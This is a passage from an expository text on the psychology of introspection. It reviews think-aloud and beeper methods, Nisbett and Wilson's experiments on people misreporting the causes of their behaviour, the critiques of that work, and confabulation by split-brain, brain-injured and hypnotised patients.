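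If memory fades this quickly, the best self-reports should be about a very short time that has only just ended. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt developed a method on this principle. His participants carry a beeper that goes off at long, unpredictable intervals through an ordinary day, and they describe what they were experiencing at the moment of the beep. Participants who have forgotten about the beeper also avoid a problem that arises in the laboratory, where a person who knows he must report a thought afterwards has to avoid introspecting until it is over.

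Hurlburt (1990), in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend The Introspection Controversy*, argues that his method improves on even the best reports in Ericsson and Simon's scheme. A person who describes what she thought during the last problem may have to cover several minutes, whereas Hurlburt's participants describe an instant. He also does not ask them why they had the experience or whether it is typical of them. He doubts that thinking aloud gives a faithful picture of thought, because speech can hardly convey everything his participants report. They often report several things happening at once, such as an image together with words. Some report inner speech that has the rhythm of a sentence but none of its sounds, and some see words in their mind's eye that differ from the ones they are saying inwardly.

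However, participants may take as long as half an hour to describe a single second. If Ericsson and Simon are right, its contents leave short-term memory long before the description is finished, and what people say after the first minute must come from long-term memory or inference. Hurlburt takes the length of the descriptions as a sign of how rich experience is and how hard it is to put into words. But it might also mean that people add detail as they talk, which is what Wundt feared. Researchers can use response times to check how many letters somebody recited, but they have no comparable way to check whether a silent sentence had a rhythm and no sounds. Hurlburt asks readers to judge his method by the descriptions it produces, and he does not claim that it must be accurate because it avoids the faults of other methods.

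### When reporting changes the thought

The remaining claim of the god's-eye view is that looking at the mind leaves it unchanged. According to Ericsson and Simon's model, saying words already in one's mind should change nothing. Turning images into words should slow a person down but leave the course of the thinking much the same. Having to explain oneself should change the thinking, because it brings in information the person would otherwise have ignored.

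Much of the evidence they review fits. In one experiment, 40 people thought aloud while working out which feature distinguished pairs of letters on slides, and 20 worked in silence. The two groups solved about equally many problems, though the people who spoke took about 50% longer. Asking for reasons, however, improved performance in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move a stack of disks from peg to peg. People who had to give a reason for each move solved the practice puzzles in fewer moves and then did better on a harder one. A follow-up found the same reduction in moves when people stated their reasons silently, so the benefit did not come from speaking.

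The students in the 1989 experiment fitted the predictions less well. Russo and colleagues compared the accuracy of students who thought aloud with that of students who worked silently and reported nothing:

| Problem | Effect of thinking aloud on accuracy | Effect on time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers | 14 points lower | 7% longer |
| Unscrambling words | No reliable change | 44% longer |
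| Choosing between gambles | 20 points higher | 22% longer |
| Completing visual patterns | No reliable change | 7% longer |

The model could account for the addition result, because a person holding partial sums in mind has little capacity left for talking. But it gave no reason to expect a change with the gambles, and some reason to expect one with the visual patterns, which students had to translate into words. In the gambling problems, a student might choose between a 32% chance of $6.90 and a 54% chance of $4.30. The second is worth slightly more on average ($2.32 against $2.21), but working this out takes tedious multiplication. Russo and colleagues suggest that students may have taken fewer shortcuts because somebody was listening. Only six students contributed to each combination of problem and method, so the exact figures may not be reliable. Russo and colleagues conclude that researchers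 should include a silent group whenever they ask people to think aloud, because theory cannot yet predict which tasks will be affected.

A report can still be accurate after a change of this kind. A student who multiplies because somebody is listening may describe the multiplication correctly, and her report would then mislead only about how she chooses gambles when she is alone.

Asking people for reasons may also change what they like. In 1991 Timothy Wilson, who had written the attack on self-reports with Nisbett, and Jonathan Schooler had 49 students taste five strawberry jams. Trained tasters for the magazine *Consumer Reports* had ranked the jams 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th among a larger set. Before rating the jams, half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, and the other half wrote about something unrelated. The ratings of students who had not analysed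 their reasons agreed fairly well with the experts', with an average correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.11 for those who had. In a second experiment on choosing college courses, students who analysed their reasons were less inclined towards the courses that former students had rated highly.

Wilson and Schooler thought that people who look for reasons find the ones that are easy to put into words, such as a jam's texture, and then adjust their opinion to match. This resembles the case of the boy at the wheel of fortune, except that here the invented account seems to have affected the judgment itself. But agreement with experts is a measure of good taste, not of whether a self-report is true. A student may have talked herself into liking a lumpy jam by the time she rated it, in which case her rating was accurate. Or she may have liked the jams just as before and given ratings that fitted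 what she had written. We can't tell which from the ratings alone.

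## How people explain the causes of their own behaviour

Like the students who wrote about jam, people often explain why they like or dislike something. Fourteen years before that experiment, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) had argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people seldom find such explanations by looking into their minds. On their account, a woman explaining her own choice does much as a stranger would, thinking about what usually leads people to make such choices and settling on something plausible.

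Several psychologists had already doubted that people can observe their own thinking. George Miller wrote that "the result of thinking, not the process of thinking" appears in consciousness. His example was recalling one's mother's maiden name. The name arrives at once, and people asked how they found it can usually say only that it came to them. Nisbett and Wilson shared these doubts but thought they went further than the evidence, which came mainly from research on perception and memory. A person who has nothing to say about how she recalled a name will talk fluently about why she took a job or got married. Anyone who denies that she can observe the processes behind those decisions has to explain where her answers come from and why they are sometimes right.

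Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their own behaviour by applying theories about what causes what, many of them learned from their culture. People report that an influence affected them if it seems a likely cause of what they did, and deny it if it seems unlikely. On this account, their explanations are correct only when the theory happens to fit, so a correct answer is not in itself evidence of introspective access.

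### Influences that people missed

To find out whether someone is right about the causes of her behaviour, researchers need to know the actual causes. In each of four experiments, Wilson and Nisbett (1978) varied part of a situation, recorded how people responded, and asked them how that part had affected their responses.

In the most famous study in the 1977 article, researchers laid out four pairs of nylon stockings on a table in a bargain store near Ann Arbor, Michigan, and asked passers-by which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, though almost nobody noticed. Of the 52 people who chose, 12% picked the pair on the far left, 17% the next, 31% the next and 40% the pair on the far right. If position had no effect, we would expect about 25% to pick each pair.

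When the researchers asked for reasons, people mentioned qualities such as the knit, sheerness or elasticity of the pair they had chosen, but nobody mentioned its position. When asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, nearly everyone said no, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer. One woman, who was taking three psychology courses and had just learned about order effects, said that it probably had. But she had chosen the second pair from the left, so even her answer seems to have come from a theory rather than introspection.

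In one study, learning the word pair "ocean-moon" made people more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. The study had 81 student participants and used eight such pairs, which on average doubled the frequency of the answers they were meant to prompt, from 10% to 20%. Straight afterwards, the researchers asked the students why they had given each answer. Students said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box. They almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all of them could still recall nearly all of the pairs. This was one of two experiments that Kozuch and Nichols later described to their own students.

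When the researchers specifically asked, about a third of participants agreed that the words had probably affected them. But Nisbett and Wilson compared the number who said this about each answer with their estimate of how many people the word pair had influenced. The first number ranged from 0% to 244% of the second, so for some answers many more people reported an influence than the researchers estimated had been influenced.

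The doubling also means that about half of the students who said Tide after learning "ocean-moon" would have said it anyway. For them, "my mother uses Tide" may be the right explanation. It may be partly right for the others too, since the word pair probably worked better on someone who already associated detergent with Tide. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that the influences they studied may often have been necessary but not sufficient, and that participants may have been right that something else mattered more. But the students failed to report that the pairs had made any difference.

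Kozuch and Nichols took their other example, the dummy pill and the electric shocks, from a 1966 experiment by Nisbett and Stanley Schachter. Nisbett and Schachter expected people to blame the pill for symptoms that the shocks had caused, and so tolerate stronger shocks. Participants who could blame the pill accepted four times as much current as those who could blame only the shocks.

An interviewer then told each person in the pill group that they had taken more shock than average and asked why. One typical answer was that the participant used to build radios at 13 or 14 and had perhaps got used to shocks. When asked whether they had thought about the pill, people typically said they had been too worried about the shocks. Only 3 of the 12 people interviewed said they had blamed the pill for their symptoms. When the interviewer explained the hypothesis, participants usually found it interesting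 and thought many people would reason that way, but said they had not done so themselves.

A similar study by Michael Storms and Nisbett gave insomniacs a dummy pill to take before bed. Those who believed it would make them alert reported falling asleep 28% sooner than on earlier nights, presumably because they blamed the pill for their restlessness and worried less about it. Those who believed it would relax them took 42% longer. The first group explained the improvement by saying that an exam was over, or that things were going better with a girlfriend. Most insisted they had forgotten about the pill as soon as they took it.

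One could reply that these people were right and the researchers had the wrong theory of how the pills worked. Nisbett and Wilson answered that this would not matter because, whatever the intermediate steps were, people's beliefs about the pill must have changed their behaviour, and they did not mention this. That is a good answer if the effect is real. If it was a fluke, the insomniacs who credited the end of their exams may have been right.

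In 1931, Norman Maier tested whether people recognise what helped them solve a problem. Participants had to tie together two cords that hung from the ceiling, too far apart for a person holding one to reach the other. When they were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging as he wandered about the room. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord and made it into a pendulum. Most then said that the idea had just dawned on them. A psychology professor reported thinking of swinging across a river and picturing monkeys swinging from trees.

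After persistent questioning, slightly less than a third of participants mentioned Maier's hint, a swinging cord. They may have been choosing the likeliest cause from what they had seen, even though they seem to have known what helped them. Maier had shown some participants a useless hint beforehand, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited it and denied that the swinging cord had played a part. A twirling weight looks more like a pendulum than a swinging cord does, so people choosing the likeliest cause would be expected to pick it.

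### Influences that people imagined

People also report influences that had no measurable effect. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some read a version without a graphic description of the baby's messy crib. Average ratings of the two versions' emotional impact were less than 0.1 apart on a seven-point scale, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had made the passage more powerful.

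Nisbett and Wilson got the idea for another study one evening when they realised that the noise of a vacuum cleaner outside the office had been distracting them. They showed students a film while somebody ran a power saw in the hall, expecting the students to enjoy the film less without realising why. The students who heard the noise gave very slightly higher ratings than those who did not, yet 55% of them said that it had lowered at least one of their ratings. The researchers had therefore been as wrong about the effect of the noise as the students were.

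However, the unchanged average is weaker evidence than it looks, because the noise might have annoyed some students and made others concentrate. In that case, many of those who complained of it could have been right. The experimenter had also just apologised for the noise, so students may have agreed that it mattered out of politeness. By contrast, most students who saw the film badly out of focus said correctly that this had not affected their ratings.

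In one study, students watched a filmed interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him being warm and enthusiastic, and half saw him being rigid and distrustful. His looks, mannerisms and accent were much the same in both films, but most students who saw the warm version found them attractive and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Students who saw the cold version denied that their dislike of the man had affected these ratings. They said these traits had made them like him less, which seems to reverse cause and effect.

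Nisbett and Wilson wrote that they had deliberately picked situations where they thought people would be wrong about the causes of their behaviour. They added that they were bad at picking them, since most of the influences they expected to matter did not, and many they expected not to matter did. Even so, we cannot estimate how often people make mistakes from studies designed to find them. Such studies can show that a sincere and confident explanation may be wrong, but the article's strongest claim, that even correct explanations do not come from introspection, needed a different kind of test.

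### Comparing participants with outsiders

The test was to ask people who had not taken part what had influenced the participants. If outsiders who only read about the situation answer as accurately as the participants do, the participants do not seem to be drawing on anything that only they can observe.

Suppose researchers serve the same soup to several hundred diners and ask them to score it out of ten. They vary four things, so that half the diners have a friendly waiter and half an indifferent one, and so on. To find the real effect of the waiter, they subtract the average score of one half from that of the other. They then ask the diners how many points each thing added to their score or took away. Finally, they give outsiders a one-line description of each thing and ask how much it would change a diner's score. These numbers are invented:

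| What the researchers varied | Real effect | Diners who have access to causes | Diners who use shared theories | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly waiter | +1.0 | +0.9 | +1.1 | +1.2 |
| Cold room | 0.0 | +0.1 | +1.0 | +0.9 |
| Heavy spoon | +0.8 | +0.7 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Loud music | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.9 | −1.0 |

Diners who have access to causes are wrong by 0.1 of a point on average. Outsiders and diners who use shared theories are both wrong by 0.65 on average, and their answers are within 0.1 of each other in every row. The waiter row doesn't help distinguish the two kinds of diner, because everybody gets it about right. The spoon row is much more useful, because the spoon made a difference that few people would guess.

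Nisbett and Nancy Bellows did a real experiment of this kind. Women read a long folder about another woman who was applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five things across the folders:

- whether it described her as physically attractive;
- whether it said that she had an excellent academic record;
- whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk;
- whether she had been in a serious car accident;
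- whether the reader expected to meet her.

The readers rated how much they liked the applicant, and how sympathetic, intelligent and flexible they thought she was. They then said how each of the five factors had affected each rating. Outsiders, who had not seen the folder, answered questions such as how much they would like somebody if they knew she was quite attractive.

Nisbett and Bellows expected readers to be accurate about intelligence, because the culture has clear ideas about what should count as a sign of it. They expected less accuracy about the other ratings, partly because earlier research had found effects that few people would predict. For example, people tend to rate somebody more favourably if they expect to meet her. These were the correlations, where 1 would be perfect agreement:

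| Rating | Readers' reports and outsiders' predictions | Readers' reports and real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The outsiders' predictions about intelligence correlated 0.98 with the real effects, so they were as accurate as the readers' reports. On the other ratings, both groups were about equally inaccurate. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that the two groups must have reached their answers in the same way. They also proposed a stricter test of awareness. Psychologists had usually counted a person as aware of an influence if she reported it correctly. Under the new test, she would have to report it more accurately than an outsider with a general description of the situation.

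The new standard was an important improvement, but the experiment was a small test of it. Each correlation rests on five pairs of numbers, one for each factor the researchers varied. Two unrelated sets of five numbers will correlate at 0.5 or stronger, positively or negatively, about 40% of the time. Chance is unlikely to explain the close agreement on intelligence, but the low correlations for the other ratings are little evidence about influences beyond these five.

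Nisbett and Wilson illustrated their theory with a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. They suspected that he had simply asked himself why people enjoy parties, and then checked that his six worst enemies had not been there. Except for that check, an outsider could have reached his explanation in the same way.

### When explanations are right

On this theory, people should explain themselves correctly whenever the real cause is easy to notice and is the sort of thing that usually has that effect. If a stranger walks up to a man, hits him and walks away, the man will correctly say that he dislikes the stranger because the stranger hit him, and anyone who saw it could give the same explanation.

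In several studies, clinical psychologists and stockbrokers made a series of diagnoses or valued a series of stocks, and then said how heavily they had relied on each piece of information. Researchers compared their answers with weights worked out statistically from their judgments. The two differed considerably, but almost all of the studies found some agreement. Nisbett and Wilson thought that these professionals were remembering how they had been trained to judge, and could have given equally accurate answers before seeing any cases. They suggested also asking the professionals about a colleague's judgments, to see whether they described their own any more accurately.

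Nisbett and Wilson thought people could know many private facts "with near certainty", including facts about their past, what they are attending to, and what they are sensing now. They were more guarded about emotions, evaluations and plans, saying only that a person has "knowledge" (their quotation marks) that is at least better than an observer's. They had reason for caution, since their own article reviewed evidence that people sometimes misjudge their attitudes. In one experiment, a skilled debater talked high-school students out of supporting the busing of children to integrate schools. The students then recalled that they had, on average, opposed it from the start, even though the researchers had said they would check these memories against the students' earlier answers.

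A person can explain her own behaviour better than an outsider when she knows private facts about herself. A woman who knows that she hates being slapped on the back by strangers will explain her bad mood after a slap better than someone who does not know this. Nisbett and Wilson held that she is applying a pattern she has noticed in her reactions, not observing the mental process that caused the mood. A friend who had noticed the same pattern could give the same explanation. They thought such cases were rare.

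They also thought that people believe they can see the causes of their own behaviour partly because they know private facts about themselves. One acquaintance insisted that he knew exactly how he had recalled his mother's maiden name. He had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. This was no doubt true, but it did not explain how he had recalled his uncle's surname. People also rarely find out that their explanations were wrong. An insomniac who blames stress can always find some, and if he sleeps soundly during a very stressful week, he can decide that he must have been exhausted.

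### Objections

Smith and Miller argued in a 1978 reply that no evidence could refute Nisbett and Wilson's claim as stated, because a participant's wrong explanation would show that she had no access to the causes of her behaviour, while a correct one would show only that she had a good theory. Comparing participants with outsiders partly answers this objection, since participants who explained their own behaviour better than outsiders could would seem to have access. But Nisbett and Wilson had already argued that such participants could be using facts about themselves that the outsiders didn't know. A fair test would have to rule that out too, and it is hard to see how an experiment could do so completely.

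Smith and Miller also objected that Nisbett and Wilson had defined causes in a way that made them impossible for participants to detect. An experimenter finds the effect of a coffee spill by comparing people who read about it with people who did not, but each participant saw only one version of the folder and could not make that comparison. This is a fair point about the experiments, but it conflicts with the folk theory. People do not usually say they would need a control group to know why they liked somebody, and the students in Arizona expected to see what led to their decisions by paying attention.

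Comparing averages can also hide accurate self-reports. Suppose loud music adds two points to Ann's score for the soup and takes two off Ben's. The average effect is zero, so outsiders who guess zero will be exactly right. Even if Ann and Ben each report the effect on themselves perfectly, their reports also average zero, and the comparison would find them no more accurate than the outsiders. Smith and Miller argued that several of the studies had used the wrong statistical tests. When they reanalysed Nisbett and Bellows's data, they found clear evidence that the readers had some access to what had influenced them. They recommended that psychologists study when people have such access instead of whether they have it.

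Smith and Miller also suspected that Nisbett and Wilson's article served to protect a theory. In studies like the one on insomnia, people's behaviour changed as the researchers predicted, but the participants did not report the thoughts that were supposed to have changed it. This would normally count against the idea that they had those thoughts, but it does not if people cannot report their mental processes. The suspicion does not show that Nisbett and Wilson were wrong, and it does not apply to the stockings study, which had nothing to do with that theory.

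Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, found the review of earlier research selective. They also suggested that participants and outsiders might agree because participants often pick up hints about what a researcher expects and try to supply it. Psychologists sometimes check for this by describing an experiment to people who have not taken part and asking how they would respond. If their answers match the participants' answers, the participants may have been responding to the hints. So when Nisbett and Bellows's readers agreed with the outsiders, both groups might have been saying what seemed to be wanted. That could well explain the answers about the noisy film. It fits the stocking study less naturally, because the interviewer's question about position practically invited people to say yes and they said no. But Nisbett and Wilson accepted that some of the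 people in that study may have been afraid of looking silly.

The psychologist Peter White thought that the idea of a mental process was too vague to support Nisbett and Wilson's argument. The man who reasoned his way from lentils to soup, for example, could report a series of states that also looks like a process. White also proposed that people explain themselves more accurately when they remember more of what happened. *A constructive replication of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson* (1987) reanalysed his data and found no evidence for this. The finding does not affect his point about vagueness, or Ericsson and Simon's reply that people report their thoughts well when someone asks soon enough, and asks for the thoughts themselves rather than for causes.

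In a 2014 review of research on unconscious influences, Ben Newell and David Shanks questioned whether the interviewers in the stocking study had asked about the right thing. A test of awareness should ask about whatever drove the choice, and position may have done so only indirectly. A shopper might work along the table from left to right, compare each pair with the best so far, and keep the newer one unless it seems worse. She would tend to end up on the right without ever choosing a pair for its position. Her denial that position affected her choice would then be reasonable, and no one asked her about the rule. Nisbett and Wilson had themselves guessed that a habit of shopping around might lead people to hold off from early items. However, this defence covers only the denial. When the interviewers asked openly why they had chosen a pair, shoppers did not mention such a rule either, but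 cited features such as the knit, which was the same in every pair.

A shopper in the stocking study who said she chose a pair for its knit may still have been reporting something true about her mind, since she may really have thought that the knit looked better. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article on the study in the journal *Philosophy*, argues that sceptics have confused a decision with what caused it. On this view, introspection about a decision is directed at the deciding itself, so a shopper could be well aware of wavering between two pairs and then settling on one without knowing why she chose it. The article also argues that sceptics have mistaken reasoning and recollection for introspection. If so, the interviewers never tested introspection, because they asked for reasons after the choice was made.

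This reading defends introspection by giving up the claim that it reveals causes. That may be sensible for a philosopher, but the stocking study challenges that part of the folk theory. Someone who says she chose a pair for its knit is making a claim about what caused her choice, as well as describing what it was like to choose.

### Wilson's later view

The argument made little progress after the 1980s. In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson and colleagues (2006) write that everybody returns to the 1977 article but hardly anybody tries to improve on it, and that White's 1988 summary found the dispute inconclusive on several levels.

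Nisbett and Wilson hedged from the beginning. They wrote that there "may be" little or no direct access, and that their studies did not show that people could never be accurate. They allowed that people might do better if somebody interrupted them in the middle of a process or trained them to attend to it. They thought they had shown that whatever access people have is not enough for accurate answers to ordinary questions asked a few seconds or minutes later.

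By 2002 Wilson had also accepted his critics' point that the distinction between states and processes was hard to maintain. He now held that a person has privileged access to the causes of her behaviour when they are conscious thoughts, and that the 1977 argument had been wrong about such cases. He thought she could only infer the causes when they were unconscious thoughts. He still thought that, in the studies that had compared strangers with people themselves, strangers explained a person's behaviour about as accurately on average as the person did, though he admitted that he found this hard to believe and that there was little research.

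Wilson (2003), in *Knowing when to ask*, added that people have access to many of their feelings, and that their reports of these feelings often predict what they do. He still thought that much of the mind is closed to introspection. Wilson and Dunn (2004), in *Self-Knowledge*, say this is usually because of how the mind is built. They hold that introspection cannot uncover most unconscious processes because consciousness never had access to them, whereas Freud thought his patients were keeping painful thoughts out of awareness and might recover them.

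The revised theory is more plausible than the original but harder to use, because anyone judging an explanation must first know whether conscious thoughts produced the behaviour. A diner who thinks "it's cold, soup would be nice" and then orders soup seems to be a clear case of conscious thought producing behaviour. But the smell of his neighbour's onions may have made him think of soup, or something he never noticed may have produced both the thought and the order. Wilson suspected that few responses come purely from conscious thoughts or purely from unconscious ones. If so, the diner may be right that he was thinking about the cold when he ordered, but still not know how much it influenced his choice.

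## Explanations given after split-brain surgery, brain injury and hypnosis

The experiments with stockings and word pairs showed that something had influenced a group, but not whether it had influenced any particular member. With some patients, researchers know what caused a particular action and that the patient could not have been aware of the cause. A patient who sincerely explains the action anyway is confabulating, a word that comes from the Latin *fabula*, "story". Bortolotti (2017) points out in *Stranger than Fiction* that a confabulated story has no more evidence behind it than fiction, but is not a lie, because the person telling it believes it.

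### What each hemisphere receives and controls

The best-known cases are people who had surgery for severe epilepsy. Surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of nerve fibres that joins the brain's two hemispheres, to stop seizures spreading. The patients seemed so ordinary afterwards that the brain researcher Roger Sperry wondered what the bundle was for. In the early 1960s his student Michael Gazzaniga began testing the patients.

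Each hemisphere receives visual information from the opposite side of the point a person is looking at, and the corpus callosum normally passes it to the other hemisphere. In split-brain tests, the patient looks at a dot in the middle of a screen while the experimenter flashes a picture or word to one side of it. *A Divided Mind* (LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga, 1977) reports experiments in which the flash lasted 100 to 150 milliseconds, too short for the patient to look towards it. The patient then answers aloud or with one hand. In most people speech depends on the left hemisphere, while each hemisphere controls the fingers of the opposite hand.

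A split-brain patient can name a picture shown on the right. When the picture is on the left, he typically says he saw nothing, but he can still point to a matching object. Gazzaniga describes these results in *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998).

### The shovel and the commands

In the late 1970s, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux asked a patient to explain an action his right hemisphere had controlled. They flashed a chicken's claw to the right of the dot and a snow scene to the left, then asked him to point to the cards that went with what he had seen. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. Both choices were correct, since the snow scene had gone to the right hemisphere, which controls the left hand.

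When they asked him about the shovel, his answer had to come from the left hemisphere, which had received only the image of the claw, though he could see the shovel and his own hand pointing to it. He replied that he had seen a claw and picked the chicken, and that "you have to clean out the chicken shed with a shovel". *Experiments With Subjects Who Have Had Their Corpus Callosum Severed*, an unsigned teaching page that gives this wording, says he offered his answer as a fact, not a guess.

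The same page describes tests in which the experimenters flashed a command to the left. When the word was "laugh", the patient laughed and, when asked why, said, "Oh...you guys are really something." *A little history goes a long way* (LeDoux, Michel and Lau, 2020) describes a similar case, in which a patient known as P.S. got up in response to "stand up" and said he had needed to stretch.

The laugh is the less convincing of the two examples, because the patient may really have been amused by the time he answered. According to Scientific American's *Spheres of Influence*, emotional stimuli shown to one hemisphere still affect the judgment of the other, since the surgery leaves deeper connections intact. He might therefore have described his feelings fairly well but been wrong about what made him laugh. This defense is harder to make for P.S., unless the command somehow made his legs stiff.

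Another test shows that patients can infer such answers from their own behavior. The experimenters told a patient to take up the position of whatever word they flashed, then flashed "boxer" to the left. The patient raised both fists and, when asked for the word, correctly said "boxer". Later they held the patient still and flashed the word again. The patient reported seeing nothing, but once released took up the stance and said the word was "boxer". The patient had evidently worked out the word from the posture, as a bystander could. When the word was "rub", the patient's left hand scratched the back of the right, and the patient guessed "itch".

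Nisbett and Wilson had argued that a correct self-report can come from inference, but in their own studies they could seldom rule out that the person knew the answer directly. In the boxer test, once the experimenters removed the evidence for such an inference, the patient could no longer give the correct answer.

### Gazzaniga's interpreter

Gazzaniga proposed that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", a mechanism that looks for explanations of events, including the person's own actions. It uses the information that reaches the left hemisphere, and produces an explanation even when that information does not include the real cause.

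Gazzaniga supports the idea with evidence that does not depend on self-reports. When split-brain patients take memory tests, the left hemisphere reports many things that were not there, while the right hemisphere is much more accurate. In another test, people guess whether a light will appear at the top or bottom of a screen. It appears at the top 80% of the time, in random order, so someone who always guesses "top" will be right 80% of the time. People instead look for a pattern and are right only 68% of the time, as expected if they guessed "top" at random on 80% of trials (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Rats learn to press only the top button, and so does the right hemisphere of a split-brain patient. When his colleagues asked patients what they were doing, the left hemisphere always supplied a theory.

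This is decent evidence that the left hemisphere is the one that looks for patterns, though doing so is a mistake only when there is no pattern to find. It is weaker evidence that only the left hemisphere interprets, because the right hemisphere usually cannot speak and so could not report an interpretation if it had one.

LeDoux and his co-authors mention a motive for these explanations as well as a mechanism. They recall that researchers drew on Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people find it stressful when events don't match their expectations. A patient who notices his body doing something he did not start would feel this stress, and a reason for the action would relieve it. The theory fits the case of standing up better than the case of the shovel, since a man who sees his hand pointing at a card during a pointing test has little reason to be disturbed.

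### Revisions since 2017

In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues reported that split-brain patients could say whether something had appeared, and where, anywhere in the visual field. They could do this with either hand, and even in words. De Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, a review that brought together researchers from both sides of the ensuing dispute, suggest that earlier patients who said they saw "nothing" on the left may have meant that they could not identify or name what was there. The review gives three possible explanations for the remaining unity, which could all be true:

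- Connections below the cortex, which the surgery spares, may carry some information across.
- Each hemisphere has some control over the arm on its own side.
- One hemisphere may pick up cues that the other produces, such as a tiny movement of the eyes or face.

This complicates the classic picture, but does little to support the patient's answer about the chicken shed. Even if he had known that something flashed on the left, he would not have known that it was snow. If anything, knowing this would make his confidence harder to excuse, since he could have said that his choice probably had to do with whatever had appeared there.

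Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, tested four new patients and found the classic split-brain pattern in the three whose corpus callosum had been completely cut. When an experimenter touched a finger, these three showed the spot correctly with the same hand on 36 of 38 trials, but showed the matching spot on the other hand on only 7 of 41, about what guessing would produce. Bekir and colleagues suspect that cues between the hemispheres explain the unity Pinto reported.

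One of the three, a woman known as TJ, gave what look like new examples of confabulation. She could not arrange four coloured blocks into a square with her right hand, and said there was something wrong with her vision. She then copied five of six patterns correctly with her left hand. She tried only two patterns with her right hand, so this is closer to an anecdote than an experiment, as Bekir and colleagues acknowledge. TJ also insisted she felt nothing when the researchers put an object in her left hand, although she could locate touches on that hand accurately.

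The fourth patient showed no sign of disconnection, although he had only about a centimetre of the corpus callosum left. According to UC Santa Barbara, his surgeon had meant to cut all of it but stopped because an artery was becoming congested. Older reports of split-brain patients are therefore hard to interpret if nobody confirmed what the surgeon had cut. P.S. had his operation in 1976, before surgeons had MRI scans, but he could not name what appeared on his left in the 1977 tests, which is good evidence that his hemispheres were disconnected.

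De Haan and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not yet show whether a split-brain patient has one conscious mind or two. If there are two, the one that talks about the shovel is explaining the other's choice and mistakes it for its own. If there is one, the patient saw the snow, in some sense, and still gave the wrong reason for his choice. Only then would this be a straightforward case of a person misreporting his own mind.

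### Brain injury and hypnosis

Doctors know confabulation better as a symptom of memory loss. Bortolotti describes Henry, a man with frontal brain damage who says correctly that he is married with four children, but thinks he has been married for four months when it has been thirty years. When someone asks how he could have four children already, he says that they are adopted, which would be a sensible explanation if he had married only four months ago. Clinicians call his mistake about the marriage primary confabulation, and the adoption story that defends it secondary confabulation.

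Korsakoff's syndrome is a memory disorder that results from a lack of vitamin B1, usually after years of heavy drinking. People who have it can fill memory gaps in much the same way. A man who has spent weeks in hospital may say that he was at work that morning. Such stories are most common early in the illness and often fade, even when the memory loss persists.

Other patients deny a disability. After a stroke in the right hemisphere, some people with a paralysed left arm insist that it works and, when they fail to lift it, say that they are tired. More rarely, people whose visual cortex no longer works deny that they are blind, and may blame the lighting when they bump into things. *Illuminating consciousness* (2026) notes that unawareness of a disability also often accompanies spatial neglect, a condition in which a person ignores everything on the left.

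Estimates of how many stroke patients deny their paralysis vary several-fold, because researchers use different standards for denial and ask at different times after the stroke, and many patients come to recognise the paralysis within weeks. Even a reliable figure would overstate how often these patients confabulate in the sense used here, because it would include those who say only that their arm is fine and give no explanation.

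Gazzaniga's idea may also apply to these patients. *The Lack of Self-Consciousness in Right Brain-Damaged Patients* (2019) proposes that information from the damaged right side no longer reaches the interpreter. A patient would then deny his paralysis because the mechanism that explains his actions has no information about the paralysis. *Hemispheric disparity theory* (2026) extends a similar idea to delusions, such as the belief that an impostor has replaced a family member. Both are proposals about where information is lost, and a patient might deny paralysis for other reasons, including ordinary fear.

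Hypnosis can produce similar explanations without brain damage. A hypnotist can tell people to do something after they wake and to forget the instruction. In the 1880s the German psychiatrist Albert Moll had a man take a flowerpot from a window, wrap it in cloth, put it on the sofa and bow to it. The man explained that the plant had looked cold, the sofa was near the fire, and he had bowed because he was pleased with his bright idea. But only some people respond to hypnosis this strongly, and those who do may be playing along or may half remember the instruction, so their sincerity is harder to judge than a split-brain patient's.

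A lack of access does not always lead people to invent a reason. Patients with blindsight, who have damage to the visual cortex, say they cannot see things in part of their visual field, but they guess what is there more accurately than chance. When the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz gave them keys to indicate whether they had seen something or were responding on some other basis, they could report that they had not seen it. People asked "Why did you do that?" are not given such an option, and the question implies that there was a reason.

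### How far this applies to healthy people

Gazzaniga thinks that everyone has an interpreter. "We're constantly explaining ourselves to ourselves," he says in BrainFacts' *Splitting the Human Brain In Two*. The split-brain cases show that a person can produce an explanation of his own action from what he can see, and state it as plainly as if he remembered deciding. The patients probably had this ability already, since it would be odd if surgery on the corpus callosum had created it.

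But the cases cannot show how often healthy people rely on it. An intact corpus callosum would have carried the snow scene across, and the patient would have said that you need a shovel for snow. He was wrong only about the information that the surgery had cut off. The argument applies to healthy people only if many causes of their behaviour also fail to reach whatever produces their explanations. The stocking study gives some reason to believe this, but the split-brain studies alone give very little.

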